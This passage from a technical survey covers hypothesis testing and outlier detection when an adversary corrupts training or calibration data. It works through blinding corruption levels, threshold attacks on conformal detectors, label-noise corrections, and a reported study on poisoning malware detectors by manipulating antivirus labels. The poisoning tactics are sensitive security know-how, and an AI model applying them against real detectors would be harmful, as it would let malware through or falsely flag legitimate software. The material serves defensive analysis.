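The lemma is about long sequences, and for short ones the correction δₙ can exceed the threshold λ. With binary data, 1,000 test symbols and 1,000 genuine training symbols, δₙ is about 0.040. A 5% false-positive limit corresponds to λ = 0.0043, so λ − δₙ is negative and the region in the lemma is empty. To get a positive threshold, the defender would need a false-positive target below about one in a trillion. Using the exact number of binary distributions, n + 1, instead of the general bound of $(n+1)^2$ halves the correction, but the target must still be below about one in a million.

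However, this correction makes the problem look harder than it is. *Second-Order Asymptotically Optimal Statistical Classification* includes simulations of Gutman's test on clean binary data, with a training sequence twice as long as the test sequence and no such correction for the number of distributions. The highest false-positive rate over all pairs of sources stayed below the theoretical limit. At 5,000 test symbols, it was falling at a rate of 0.00134 per symbol (in natural logarithms), close to the predicted 0.00123. The paper attributes the gap to the counting argument, which is usually loose for short sequences.

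The same paper has a formula for what a finite sequence costs a defender who wants few misses. The largest false-positive exponent compatible with a miss probability of at most ε is

$$h(P_Y,P_X)-\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\;z_{\varepsilon},$$

up to a term of order (log n)/n, where V measures how much the evidence varies from symbol to symbol and $z_\varepsilon$ is the normal quantile (1.645 for ε = 5%). For clean sources with 70% and 50% ones and 1,000 symbols from each, the exponent falls from 0.061 to about 0.039.

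Requiring a finite alphabet is more restrictive than it looks because the correction δₙ is proportional to the alphabet's size. With the 256 byte values and 1,000 symbols per sequence, δₙ is about 5.1 bits, but h cannot exceed 2 bits for sequences of equal length. Each sequence would need about 228,000 symbols to reduce δₙ to 0.040, its value in the binary example. Real-valued measurements must be grouped into finitely many bins before the lemma applies.

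The samples must also be independent. Gutman extended his clean-data results to Markov sources, in which each symbol depends on a few before it, but Barni and Tondi's proof for corrupted training covers only sources without memory. Network traffic that arrives in bursts, for instance, would have fewer effective samples than the number used in the formulas.

Finally, Barni and Tondi consider only detectors that use symbol frequencies alone. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* makes this restriction explicit because an attacker who edits a test sequence can leave traces in the order of its symbols, even if the source has no memory. If the attacker always turned the first hundred zeros into ones, a detector that used the order would detect the long run of ones at the start. The lemma does not cover detectors that use order. An attacker can avoid leaving these traces by choosing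 at random which zeros to change, and then a detector gains nothing from using the order.

The comparison is also limited to detectors that fix the length of the test sequence in advance. *Achievable Error Exponents for Two-Phase Multiple Classification* (Zhou, Diao and Bai, 2022) studies a test for clean data that classifies a sequence by comparing it with several training sequences, and collects a second batch of test data only if the first is inconclusive. The test comes close to the error exponents of the best test that can stop at any time, with almost no increase in the average amount of data. But a second batch would not help to distinguish the two worlds.

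Barni and Tondi say in their 2021 monograph that the theory is difficult to apply in practice, because it is hard to build precise statistical models of the data that machine-learning systems usually handle. A malware detector, for example, does not receive a long run of independent symbols from a small alphabet, so its designer cannot simply implement the formula for the region. The reasoning behind the first half of the lemma carries over more easily, since it does not depend on a particular alphabet. If a detector accepts whenever any permissible remainder of the training set would have led it to accept, added fakes cannot raise its false-positive rate above what the genuine samples alone would have given.

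## How the cost grows with the corrupted fraction

With 700 ones among 1,200 training samples, a defender who suspected 200 fakes had to accept every share of ones from 50% to 70%. That interval depends on the training set, which the attacker partly controls. Measuring how much the guarantee weakens detection therefore requires finding which alternative sources Y could get past the detector with some choice of fakes.

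Barni and Tondi call two sources distinguishable if both error probabilities shrink exponentially, at any positive rates, as the sequences grow. They let λ, the exponent in the false-positive target, go to zero. This favours the defender, since a smaller λ means a smaller acceptance region. A source that escapes detection in this limit also escapes under every stricter target.

### Sources that an additive attacker can hide

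Suppose X emits 70% ones and Y emits 30%. The clean training sequence has 700 ones and 300 zeros, and the attacker adds 400 zeros, which lowers the share of ones from 70% to 50%. The defender suspects 400 fakes and tries every way of discarding 400 samples. One way is to discard 400 ones, which leaves 300 ones and 700 zeros and lowers the share from 50% to 30%. This matches Y exactly, so the detector accepts the attacker's data.

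For a general alphabet, let Q be the distribution of the fakes and Q′ that of the samples the defender discards. When λ is near zero, the detector accepts only an exact match, so Y escapes if some Q and Q′ satisfy

$$P_Y=P_X+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(Q-Q').$$

Since Q sums to one, the difference Q − Q′ can raise the probabilities of some symbols by at most one in total. The symbols that Y emits more often than X can therefore gain at most α/(1 − α), and this gain is the total variation distance. Hence Y can escape only if

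$$\mathrm{TV}(P_X,P_Y)\le\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The condition is also sufficient. The attacker puts its fakes on the symbols that Y emits more often than X, and the defender's search discards symbols that Y emits less often. If the attacker has fakes left over, it can make them imitate X, and the search can cancel them by discarding the same number of samples with the same distribution.

The training sets in the two-worlds argument match at this distance, so no detector could do better with the same information.

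A defender who took the training set at face value would miss fewer attacks but have more false positives. To bring this defender's estimate of the share of ones down to 30%, the attacker would need to add about 1,333 zeros to the 1,000 genuine samples, making 57% of the training set fake. Against the worst-case detector, 400 zeros (29%) are enough, because it assumes a lower share of ones than the training set shows.

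Swapping X and Y does not change the condition. Barni and Tondi remark that this may seem counterintuitive, because the attacker can add samples but not remove any. Suppose X emits the letters a and b equally often, while Y emits 45% a, 45% b and 10% c. The attacker can add 100 c's to 500 a's and 500 b's. When the defender then tries discarding 50 a's and 50 b's, the remaining samples match Y.

If the sources are exchanged, so that X emits c and Y does not, the genuine samples are 450 a's, 450 b's and 100 c's, and the attacker cannot delete the c's. It adds 50 a's and 50 b's, which produces the same training set as in the first case, with 500 a's, 500 b's and 100 c's. In its search, the defender tries discarding all the c's as possible fakes. If the defender instead treated every sample as genuine, this second attack would never work perfectly, because adding samples only dilutes the c's.

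### The blinding corruption level

The smallest α at which two sources become indistinguishable is the blinding corruption level. Setting α/(1 − α) equal to the distance gives

$$\alpha_b=\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P_X,P_Y)}{1+\mathrm{TV}(P_X,P_Y)}.$$

The ratio α/(1 − α) is the number of fakes per genuine sample, and the attacker needs it to reach the TV distance between the sources. If one source produces 70% ones and the other 30%, the distance is 0.4, so the attacker needs 400 fakes per 1,000 genuine samples, and α_b is 400/1,400, or 0.286.

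The level never exceeds one half, and it reaches one half only if X and Y have no symbol in common. At that point half the training samples are fake, and a defender who knows only the proportion cannot tell which half is genuine.

These levels assume that λ is close to zero. With a larger λ, a smaller corrupted fraction is enough to stop the defender from telling the sources apart. A λ of 0.01 corresponds to a false-positive target of about one in a thousand at 1,000 test symbols. At that value, with a very long training sequence, the blinding level for a source with 70% ones against a source with 30% ones drops from 0.286 to about 0.256.

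The choice of alphabet also affects the blinding level. Merging symbols never increases the TV distance, and when the distance falls, the blinding level falls too. Suppose X emits three symbols with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and Y emits them with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The distance is 0.3 and the blinding level is 0.23. If the defender merges the first two symbols, the distance falls to 0.1 and the level to 0.09. Merging also reduces the finite-length correction δₙ, so the defender has to weigh that benefit against making the detector easier to blind.

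Larger units of data can help the defender if the attacker has to corrupt whole units. Suppose the training data arrive in blocks of ten symbols, the attacker can insert fake blocks but not alter genuine ones, and the defender can see where each block begins. The defender can then treat the number of ones in each block as a single symbol. For sources with 70% and 30% ones, the TV distance between the distributions of this count is about 0.80, which raises the blinding level from 0.286 to about 0.445. Longer blocks bring it closer to one half. The gain disappears if the attacker can shuffle the individual symbols, as in Barni and Tondi's model. An attacker who could instead alter one symbol in every block would corrupt every block by changing only a tenth of the data.

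### When the attacker replaces samples

By swapping a share α of the genuine samples for fakes, a replacement attacker can move the empirical distribution of the training set by a TV distance of up to α. The best detector has the same form as before, except that the defender now imagines undoing the swaps. It accepts if

$$\min_{Q_R,\,Q_A}\;h\bigl(P_{\text{test}},\,P_{\text{train}}+\alpha(Q_R-Q_A)\bigr)\le\lambda-\delta_n ,$$

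where $Q_R$ is the distribution of the samples that the attacker may have removed and $Q_A$ that of the fakes it may have put in their place. Here too Barni and Tondi prove that the defender has a dominant strategy, in the version of the game where the attacker sees the sequence from Y before corrupting the training set. They note that the extension to an attacker who does not see it is easy.

The attacker can move the training distribution by α, and the defender's search can move it by another α. By the triangle inequality, no source further than 2α from X can escape. Every source within 2α does escape, because the attacker can make the training set look like the midpoint between X and Y, which is at most α from each. The condition and the blinding level are therefore

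$$\mathrm{TV}(P_X,P_Y)\le 2\alpha,\qquad \alpha_b=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_X,P_Y).$$

If one source produces 70% ones and another, Y, produces 30%, the level is 0.2. In a training set of 1,000 examples from the first source, the attacker turns 200 of the 700 ones into zeros, which leaves 500 of each. The same set would result if Y had produced 300 ones and the attacker had turned 200 zeros into ones, so the defender has to consider that possibility too.

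Barni and Tondi's preprint gives a blinding level of 0.1 for this example, but its general formula, the L1 distance divided by four, gives 0.2. The two sources differ by 0.4 in the probability of a one and by 0.4 in the probability of a zero, so the L1 distance is 0.8. For the two-symbol case, Barni and Tondi instead divide |p − q| = 0.4 by four, apparently mistaking it for the L1 distance.

Counting samples confirms that the two sources can produce the same training set once the corrupted fraction reaches 0.2. With 1,000 samples, replacing 100 can lower the 70% source from 700 ones to 600 and raise the 30% source from 300 to 400, so the training sets still differ. Replacing 200 can bring both to 500.

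| TV distance between the sources | Blinding level, addition | Blinding level, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.286 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 0.444 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Replacing a sample has a stronger effect than adding one because it removes an original sample as well as inserting a corrupted one. Adding a zero to 1,000 samples with 700 ones lowers the share of ones by about 0.07 percentage points, while swapping a one for a zero lowers it by 0.1. The defender's search also reaches further under replacement for the same reason.

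For a given α, the difference between the two distances, 2α − α/(1 − α), is largest at α = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29, where replacement can hide sources up to 0.59 from X and addition only up to 0.41. The absolute difference is small when α is small, and Barni and Tondi describe the two regions as very similar in that case. But the ratio of the distances is 2(1 − α), so replacement still reaches nearly twice as far, and a defender looking for a subtle deviation would be wrong to treat the two attacks as equivalent. For example, replacing 10% of the samples hides as many sources as adding fakes until they make up 16.7% of the total.

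### The cost before blinding

Below the blinding level, the detector can still make both errors as rare as the defender likes, but it needs more test data to do so. Barni and Tondi calculate how fast the false-negative probability falls. If $m_1$ is the number of genuine training samples, n the number of test samples, and λ is near zero, the best false-negative exponent under addition is

$$E=\min_R\left[\frac{m_1}{n}\,D(R\|P_X)+\min_{P:\ \mathrm{TV}(P,R)\le\alpha/(1-\alpha)}D(P\|P_Y)\right].$$

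The attacker needs some luck to cause a miss, and the formula is based on the most likely way to get it. The genuine training samples may happen to have a distribution R that differs from X, and the first term measures how unlikely this is. The attacker's own sequence may also happen to have a distribution P that differs from Y and that the attacker can hide, given R. The second term measures how unlikely such a sequence is.

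The fake samples add no term to the exponent, because the attacker chooses them rather than relying on chance. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) finds the same when the adversary controls some of the test samples instead of the training samples. In that model the number of corrupted samples is random, so the exponent has an additional term for the probability that the adversary gets more than its expected share. Barni and Tondi fix the corrupted fraction α, so they need no such term.

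If the training sequence is much longer than the test sequence, a misleading R is too improbable to matter, so the exponent E depends only on the divergence between Y and the nearest source that the attacker can hide. For 70% against 30% ones, the share of ones in that source is 0.7 − α/(1 − α) under addition and 0.7 − 2α under replacement. The exponents below are calculated from these shares. The number of test samples needed for a given miss probability is roughly proportional to 1/E, which gives the multiples of the clean-data requirement.

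| α | Exponent, addition (bits) | Test samples, addition | Exponent, replacement (bits) | Test samples, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.489 | 1 | 0.489 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.370 | 1.3 times | 0.277 | 1.8 times |
| 0.10 | 0.257 | 1.9 times | 0.126 | 3.9 times |
| 0.15 | 0.156 | 3.1 times | 0.033 | 15 times |
| 0.20 | 0.072 | 6.8 times | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 33 times | 0 | no number is enough |
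| 0.286 | 0 | no number is enough | 0 | no number is enough |

The first row is Stein's lemma, the classical result for clean data, which gives D(P_X‖P_Y) as the best exponent. Guarding against 5% of added fakes requires about a third more test data. Near the blinding level, the amount of test data needed rises sharply because the exponent shrinks with the square of the distance to that level. At α = 0.28, the defender would need more than 1,000 times as many test samples as with clean data.

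A defender who guards against a corrupted fraction α needs more test samples even if nobody has corrupted the training data. But if the attacker adds no effective fakes, the region is smaller than the one used for the table. When all the suspected fakes imitate X, only the defender's discards widen the region. At α = 0.2, the lowest accepted share of ones is then (0.7 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.625, compared with 0.45 after the best attack. The exponent is 0.324 bits, so the precaution alone requires about 1.5 times as many test samples, and the best attack raises this to 6.8 times.

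Exponents describe long sequences, but the multiples of the clean-data requirement look much the same for ordinary error limits. Suppose the defender has a very long training sequence and wants both error probabilities to be at most 5%. By the normal approximation, it needs about 17 test symbols with clean data, 35 at α = 0.1 (about 2.1 times as many), 133 at α = 0.2 (about 7.8 times) and 649 at α = 0.25 (about 38 times).

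A shorter training sequence lowers the exponents without changing the multiples much. With one genuine training sample per test sample, the formula gives 0.252 bits for clean data, 0.134 at α = 0.1 and 0.037 at α = 0.2. The clean-data exponent is about half of what a long training sequence would give, but the multiples are still about 1.9 and 6.8. Collecting more training data therefore makes the detector faster at every α below the blinding level, but it does not change that level as long as the attacker's share stays the same.

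### When the attacker also alters the test data

So far, the attacker has submitted its data from Y unchanged. If it may also edit them, the detector has to withstand both attacks at once. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, measured how much editing an attacker needs when the defender's knowledge of X is clean. They used the earth mover distance, which treats two distributions as two ways of piling up the same amount of earth. Moving some earth from one position to another costs the amount moved times a price for that move, and the distance is the lowest total cost of turning one pile into the other:

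$$\mathrm{EMD}(P,V)=\min_{S}\sum_{i,j}S(i,j)\,d(i,j).$$

Here S(i, j) is the share of all symbols that the attacker changes from i to j, and d(i, j) is the cost of such a change. Summing S(i, j) over j must give P(i), the share of symbol i before the changes, and summing over i must give V(j), the share of symbol j after them.

If changing a symbol counts as one and leaving it alone counts as zero, the average change per symbol is the fraction of symbols the attacker changes. To raise the share of ones from 30% to 70%, the attacker must change 40% of the symbols from zero to one, so the earth mover distance is 0.4. The security margin is the smallest allowed average change per symbol at which the attacker wins, so the sources are distinguishable only below it. With clean training data, the margin equals the earth mover distance.

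The margin measures resistance to an attacker who chooses the edits well. Random noise of the same strength does much less damage. If a faulty channel flips each symbol from Y with probability 0.4, the share of ones rises from 30% to only 46%, because the channel also turns some ones into zeros. A defender can still distinguish this from a share of 70%.

Barni and Tondi also proved that the margin is the same whether the defender knows X exactly or learns it from clean samples. They had found earlier that learning X lets the attacker pass off strictly more sources for a fixed λ, but this difference disappears as λ goes to zero. Having to learn X slows the defender down, but only corrupted training data lowers the margin.

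With corruption, the attacker no longer has to turn Y into X. It only has to edit its data until they resemble some source V that the fakes can hide:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(P_Y,V)\le L\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{TV}(V,P_X)\le\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

where L is the allowed average change per symbol. For replacement, the second limit is 2α. With two symbols, where $q=P_X(1)$ and $p=P_Y(1)$, the security margin is

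$$|q-p|-\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\ \text{ for addition,}\qquad |q-p|-2\alpha\ \text{ for replacement,}$$

until it reaches zero at the blinding level. For 70% against 30% ones, 10% corruption reduces the margin from 0.4 to 0.289 under addition and to 0.2 under replacement. At 20% it is 0.15 under addition and zero under replacement. The formulas also hold for larger alphabets if every change of symbol costs the same, with the TV distance in place of |q − p|.

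Increasing the ratio of fake to genuine training samples therefore does the same damage as increasing the fraction of edited test symbols by the same amount. An attacker who controls 10% of the training set and edits 13.9% of the test symbols does as much damage as one who controls 20% and edits none. Both attackers reduce the false-negative exponent to 0.072 bits.

Whether an attacker makes fewer changes by adding fake training samples or by editing test sequences depends on how many sequences it plans to disguise. With 100,000 genuine training samples, it takes about 11,100 fakes to bring α to 0.1, and they save 111 edits in every test sequence of 1,000 symbols. After 100 sequences, the edits saved equal the fakes added. An attacker with only one sequence to disguise would do better to edit it, if it can.

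The margin may not fall this evenly when some edits cost more than others. Suppose a normal sensor always reads 0, while the attacker's data read 0 in 49% of cases, 1 in 50% and 100 in 1%. If the cost of an edit is the size of the change, the earth mover distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.5, and two thirds of it comes from the readings of 100. The attacker can now add ten fake readings of 100 to 1,000 genuine zeros. The defender has to allow for the possibility that ten of the zeros are the fakes instead, in which case 1% of the genuine readings are 100. The attacker can therefore leave its own readings of 100 alone and edit only the 1s, at an average cost of 0.5, so corrupting just under 1% of the training set cuts the security margin by two thirds.

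In this example the attacker uses fakes in place of the largest edits. Barni and Tondi show that this is the best plan in general. The attacker leaves a fraction α/(1 − α) of its data unchanged and changes the rest as little as possible. The first few fakes can therefore save the most editing, so the detector may have lost most of its security margin even if the blinding level is far above the suspected α.

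## The case that ordinary contamination already keeps false positives low

Guarding against corruption reduces the number of detections even when nobody attacks. There is good evidence that the precaution is also unnecessary under ordinary conditions, because stray outliers in the training data usually lower the false-positive rate. For example, a bank might collect past card payments to train a detector on what legitimate ones look like. Those payments will include a few unnoticed frauds, which look unusual and so make the detector more tolerant of unusual payments. It then flags fewer legitimate payments than the bank had allowed for, and also fewer frauds.

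Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, support this view with a proof and experiments on nine data sets. They accept that an adversary could in theory raise the false-positive rate, but think this is less common in practice.

### Setting a threshold on a calibration set

Their detectors judge one input at a time. A model trained on separate data gives each input a score, and a higher score means a more unusual input. To choose a threshold, the defender scores a calibration set of m inputs that are supposed to be legitimate. The conformal p-value of a new input is roughly the share of calibration inputs that score at least as high:

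$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{1+m}.$$

The detector flags the input if p is at most φ. With 1,000 calibration inputs and φ = 5%, it flags any input that scores above the 50th highest calibration score.

If the calibration set is clean and the new input is legitimate, all 1,001 scores come from the same source. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it lands in the top 50 with probability 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This holds for every normal source and every model. A bad model misses many attacks, but its false-positive rate still stays within the limit.

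This rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 inputs, the rate for a single set will usually lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

### Why stray outliers lower the rate

Now suppose that 950 of the 1,000 calibration inputs are legitimate and 50 are strays. Adding a legitimate test input makes 1,001 scores, and the test input is a false positive if its score is in the top 50. Each stray in the top 50 leaves one fewer place for the 951 legitimate inputs, each of which is equally likely to be the test input. If 30 strays are in the top 50, legitimate inputs fill the other 20 places, and the false-positive rate is about 20/951, or 2.1%.

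Lemma 2.2 of Bashari and colleagues makes this precise. Let $m_1$ be the number of legitimate calibration inputs, $m_2$ the number of strays, and H the share of strays that score above the threshold. Then

$$P_{\text{fp}}\ \le\ \varphi-\frac{m_2}{m_1+1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[H]-\varphi\bigr).$$

The rate therefore stays below φ if, on average, more than a share φ of the outliers score above the threshold. If φ is 5%, random scores would put about 5% of the outliers above the threshold, so the model only has to recognise outliers somewhat better than chance. According to the paper, the condition holds if the model is reasonably accurate and the outliers are not adversarial. It can fail if the outliers score lower than normal data, and then contamination may raise the false-positive rate.

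Three of the nine data sets are tables of records, one of them credit-card transactions. In the other six, the normal data are small photographs from CIFAR-10 and the outliers are images from six other collections, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. The experiments contaminated the training and calibration sets at the same rate and repeated each measurement on 100 random data splits.

The table gives averages over the six image sets. Each cell shows the measured false-positive rate, then the ratio of outliers the model detected with a clean calibration set to those it detected with a contaminated one.

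| Strays in the calibration set | φ = 1% | φ = 2% | φ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8%; 1.17 times | 1.7%; 1.10 times | 2.7%; 1.06 times |
| 3% | 0.5%; 1.55 times | 1.2%; 1.33 times | 1.9%; 1.24 times |
| 5% | 0.4%; 1.96 times | 0.9%; 1.67 times | 1.5%; 1.45 times |

The false-positive rate also stayed below its target on tabular data. Contamination reduces detections most when the target is low and there are many contaminating points, because those points then make up most of the few training scores allowed above the threshold.

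The lemma also predicts the size of the effect well. When handwritten digits made up 5% of the calibration set and φ was 1%, the detector caught 13.1% of the digits in the test data. If the same share of the 150 digits in the calibration set scored above the threshold, the lemma implies a false-positive rate of at most 0.36%. The measured rate was 0.3%. For outliers from CIFAR-100, which are photographs that resemble the normal ones more closely, the bound is 0.51% and the measured rate was 0.5%.

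These results are reassuring for a defender who cares mainly about false positives. But contamination also makes the detector miss more outliers. With a clean calibration set, the same model would have caught about 33% of the digits. Bashari and colleagues therefore treat contamination as a problem of lost detections, and test ways of recovering those detections by trimming the calibration set.

### Classifiers that learn from wrong labels

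Detectors that learn from labelled examples of both sources behave similarly. In a 2021 example from Yao and colleagues, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for legitimate inputs and 2 for attacks. Of the examples labelled legitimate, 15% are really attacks. A threshold of 2.52 flags 5% of the examples labelled legitimate, but only 0.6% of the truly legitimate inputs. It misses about 70% of the attacks, whereas a threshold that flagged 5% of the truly legitimate inputs would miss about 36%.

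Another test used 4,601 emails, with some labels changed so that 5% of the training emails labelled legitimate were spam and 5% of those labelled spam were legitimate. It applied a standard Neyman-Pearson method, which allows the true false-positive rate to exceed its limit, here 10%, in at most 10% of repetitions. With four different classifiers, the rate exceeded the limit in 0% to 0.4% of 1,000 repetitions, so the classifiers were much more conservative than necessary. One based on random forests missed 15.2% of spam, and one based on linear discriminant analysis missed 31.4%.

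A correction for the wrong labels reduced these figures to 12.0% and 22.6% and kept the false-positive guarantee. It estimates how far the false-positive rate on noisy labels overstates the true rate, and lowers the threshold to match. The defender must know how many labels are wrong, or have a figure that is certainly not too high. In a simulation with 5% wrong labels in each class, a defender who assumed 7% exceeded the false-positive limit in 14% of repetitions with 200 training examples per class, and in 46% with 2,000. More data made the failure more frequent because the estimates became more precise around the wrong value.

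A defender with only a rough guess at the amount of corruption cannot assume that guessing high is cautious, because the worst-case design needs an upper bound but the correction for label noise needs a lower bound.

More recently, Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, estimate the noise rates from the noisy data instead of needing them in advance. They first show that this is impossible without further assumptions, because different pairs of sources with different rates of wrong labels can produce the same data. Their method therefore assumes that, within each true class, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the input. It also assumes that the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' densities is linear in features the defender has chosen.

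The method works well when both assumptions hold. In one simulation, 10% of the labels in each class were wrong, the false-positive limit φ was 5%, and there were 5,000 training examples per class. A classifier that ignored the noise had a false-positive rate of 0.6% but missed 62% of the other class, while the new method had a false-positive rate of 5.0% and missed 28%. With heavier-tailed data that violated the second assumption, the new method's false-positive rate was 6.1%, somewhat over the limit. An attacker who chooses which inputs to mislabel would violate the first assumption.

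The same paper shows that the reassuring results for ignoring noise with two classes do not carry over to systems that have more classes and limit the error rates of several at once. In one simulation with three classes and 6.7% wrong labels, the limits were 10% for one class and 12% for another. A classifier that ignored the noise kept the first error rate at about 7%, but the second rose to 16% and stayed there as the training set grew from 5,000 to 25,000 examples. This is probably because the limits compete, since inputs assigned to one class to meet its limit may belong to the other.

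### The same threshold against a deliberate attacker

In all these experiments, the outliers or wrong labels entered the data at random, but an attacker can choose them. In the earlier example, the attacker controls 50 of 1,000 calibration inputs (α = 5%), φ is 5%, and the threshold is at the 50th highest score.

The attacker could add 50 fakes that score higher than every legitimate input and so take all of the top 50 places. A legitimate test input is then flagged only if it scores higher than the lowest fake, which happens with probability at most 1/951, or about 0.1%. To get a particular input past the detector later, the attacker can simply add 50 copies of it, because its p-value is then at least 51/1,001, just over 5%. With 49 copies, the p-value could still be 50/1,001, just under 5%, and the detector would catch the input.

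An attacker who wants false alarms would instead add 50 very low fake scores. The threshold is then the 50th highest of the 950 genuine scores, and the false-positive rate rises to 50/951, or about 5.3%. The attacker can't raise the rate further by adding different scores, even after seeing the genuine ones, because added scores never push the threshold below the 50th highest genuine score. In general, the rate is at most about φ/(1 − α).

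Replacement is more harmful. If the attacker replaces the 50 highest of 1,000 genuine scores with low ones, the 50th highest remaining score was originally the 100th highest. The false-positive rate is then 100/1,001, or about 10%.

| What the attacker does | Where the threshold ends up | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50th highest of 1,000 genuine scores | 5.0% |
| Adds 50 fakes with top scores | Above all 950 genuine scores | At most 0.1% |
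| Adds 50 fakes with low scores | 50th highest of 950 genuine scores | 5.3% |
| Replaces the 50 top scores with low ones | 100th highest of 1,000 genuine scores | 10.0% |

The view that contamination does little harm to false positives therefore holds even in the worst case, provided the attacker can only add samples. A defender who insists on 5% can move the threshold from the 50th highest score to the 47th, which gives a rate of at most 47/951, or 4.9%, and loses very few detections. In the earlier coin example, 200 added zeros raised the false-positive rate above 99.9% because the test data was 1,000 symbols long. A moderate shift in the training data becomes obvious over that many symbols, but it has little effect on how often a single input crosses a threshold.

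A low false-positive rate is harder to guarantee when corruption can replace genuine calibration inputs, because the defender has to allow for the possibility that the 50 highest genuine scores are missing. Even a detector that flags only inputs scoring above all 1,000 calibration inputs would then have a false-positive rate of 51/1,001, or 5.1%, which is over the 5% limit. A threshold detector with a 5% guarantee could therefore never flag anything.

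Misses are a problem under both kinds of attack. Fifty high-scoring fakes blind the ordinary detector, and 47 blind the one with the slightly higher threshold. The false-positive rate also falls, so a defender who monitors only false alarms would think the detector was working unusually well.

### Why a single input is easier to hide than a sequence

These numbers follow from the two-worlds argument. Suppose all the attacker's inputs are of one kind, c, which the normal source never produces, and the attacker adds copies of c until they make up a share α of a large training set. The same set could have come from a normal source that produces c with probability β = α/(1 − α), with fakes that look like ordinary inputs. If β is greater than φ, a detector that always flags c breaks the limit in this second world. A detector with a worst-case guarantee and a fixed rule must then accept c, and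 every attack gets through. This happens as soon as

$$\alpha>\frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi},$$

which is 4.8% for φ = 5% and about 0.5% for φ = 0.5%. The stricter the limit on false positives, the fewer fakes the attacker needs. With replacement, β can be as large as 2α, so a share of φ/2 is enough.

A randomised detector loses power more gradually. It can flag c with probability φ/β and stay within the limit, so with φ = 5% it catches at most 45% of the attacks when α = 10% and at most 20% when α = 20%.

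For long test sequences, by contrast, the blinding level for two such sources is 50%. A single c is unremarkable if the normal source produces c 5% of the time, but ten in a row would be extraordinary. If the defender knows that n inputs came from the same source and judges them together, a legitimate source produces n copies of c with probability $\beta^n$. The attacker must raise this above φ, which takes far more fakes:

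| Inputs judged together | Added share that blinds a fixed rule, φ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 43% |
| Very many | 50% |

Grouping inputs can help the defender more than any adjustment to the threshold, but only if the attacker has to send several suspicious inputs that the defender can connect. It doesn't work for a malware scanner, because the scanner has to classify each file separately and one malicious file is enough to do the damage.

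The image experiments show that the effect of contamination depends heavily on which points contaminate the data. At 5% contamination and φ = 1%, there were about five times as many stray points as an attacker would have needed to stop the detector from catching any outliers. The detector still caught between 10% and 14% of the outliers in each of the six sets, because most of the stray points had ordinary scores that fell below the threshold.

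### When a small share dominates a rare kind of input

An overall share also says little about what happens to an uncommon kind of input. Suppose a particular type of installation program accounts for 0.1% of legitimate files, or 100 in a training set of 100,000. If an attacker adds 1,000 fakes that all resemble these programs, they make up only 1% of the whole set but 91% of the examples of that type. If a share r of the genuine samples is of the rare type and all the fakes imitate it, the fakes' share within the type is

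$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,r}.$$

If fakes labelled "malicious" outnumber legitimate installers of the same type in the training data, a classifier may learn to flag every legitimate installer of that type. This would raise the overall false-positive rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so the detector could still meet a 0.5% limit while blocking all the products of the company that makes the installers.

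*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that attackers could do this to malware detectors. Developers often train such detectors on files labelled by antivirus engines. A small change to a file can reverse an engine's verdict but leave the file looking almost the same to a learned detector. Yang, Wang and colleagues used this to test evasion, in which the detector learns to accept a chosen piece of malware, and false accusation, in which it learns to flag a chosen harmless program.

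Their data set had about 241,000 Windows files, half of them malware, and they used it to train eight detectors of different designs. They attacked 30 pieces of malware and 30 harmless programs at the same time. The detectors had classified all 60 correctly before the poisoning. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when 13 antivirus engines supplied the labels and a file counted as harmless only if all 13 agreed that it was.

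| Poisoned share per target | Poisoned share overall | Evasion | False accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | 0.22% | 54% | 58% |
| 0.007% | 0.40% | 70% | 71% |
| 0.015% | 0.96% | 84% | 80% |
| 0.030% | 1.9% | 85% | 81% |
| 0.060% | 3.7% | 97% | 88% |

The overall share is large in the last row only because there were 60 targets. In separate tests with a single target, a share of 0.060% was enough to make all eight detectors accept the WannaCry ransomware, and enough to make all eight flag a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software.

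Poisoning hardly changed the detectors' overall accuracy. Their average F1 score, which combines false positives and misses, was 97.43% with clean training data and at least 97.28% with poisoned data. In a test set with equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, that drop means the sum of the two error rates rose by about 0.3 percentage points. The 30 harmless targets are about 0.12% of the harmless files in the test set, so a defender who measured the average false-positive rate could easily overlook them. Six existing defences against poisoning made little difference, and with labels from the 13 engines, 82% to 87% of the attacks still succeeded.

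Yang and colleagues also submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a public service that collects verdicts from more than 70 antivirus engines. For 30 harmless programs, the average number of engines that flagged the file rose from 0 to about 26. People who build training sets commonly label a file malicious if about 10 or more engines flag it, so they would have mislabeled these programs. For 30 pieces of malware, the average fell from about 52 to 29, which is still far too many for a harmless label. Making harmless programs look malicious was therefore the more practical attack on VirusTotal, although worst-case theory usually assumes an attacker who wants malware to go undetected.

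These experiments show what an attacker could do if a developer collected the altered files, not how often real attackers try. A developer who checked where files came from, or limited the number of near-identical copies, might keep many of the altered files out. But the attack requires no access to the detector or knowledge of its design, and anyone can submit files to the service. It would therefore be unwise to assume that contamination in a malware scanner's training data resembles the random contamination in the image experiments.

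## The case for cleaning or isolating the training data first

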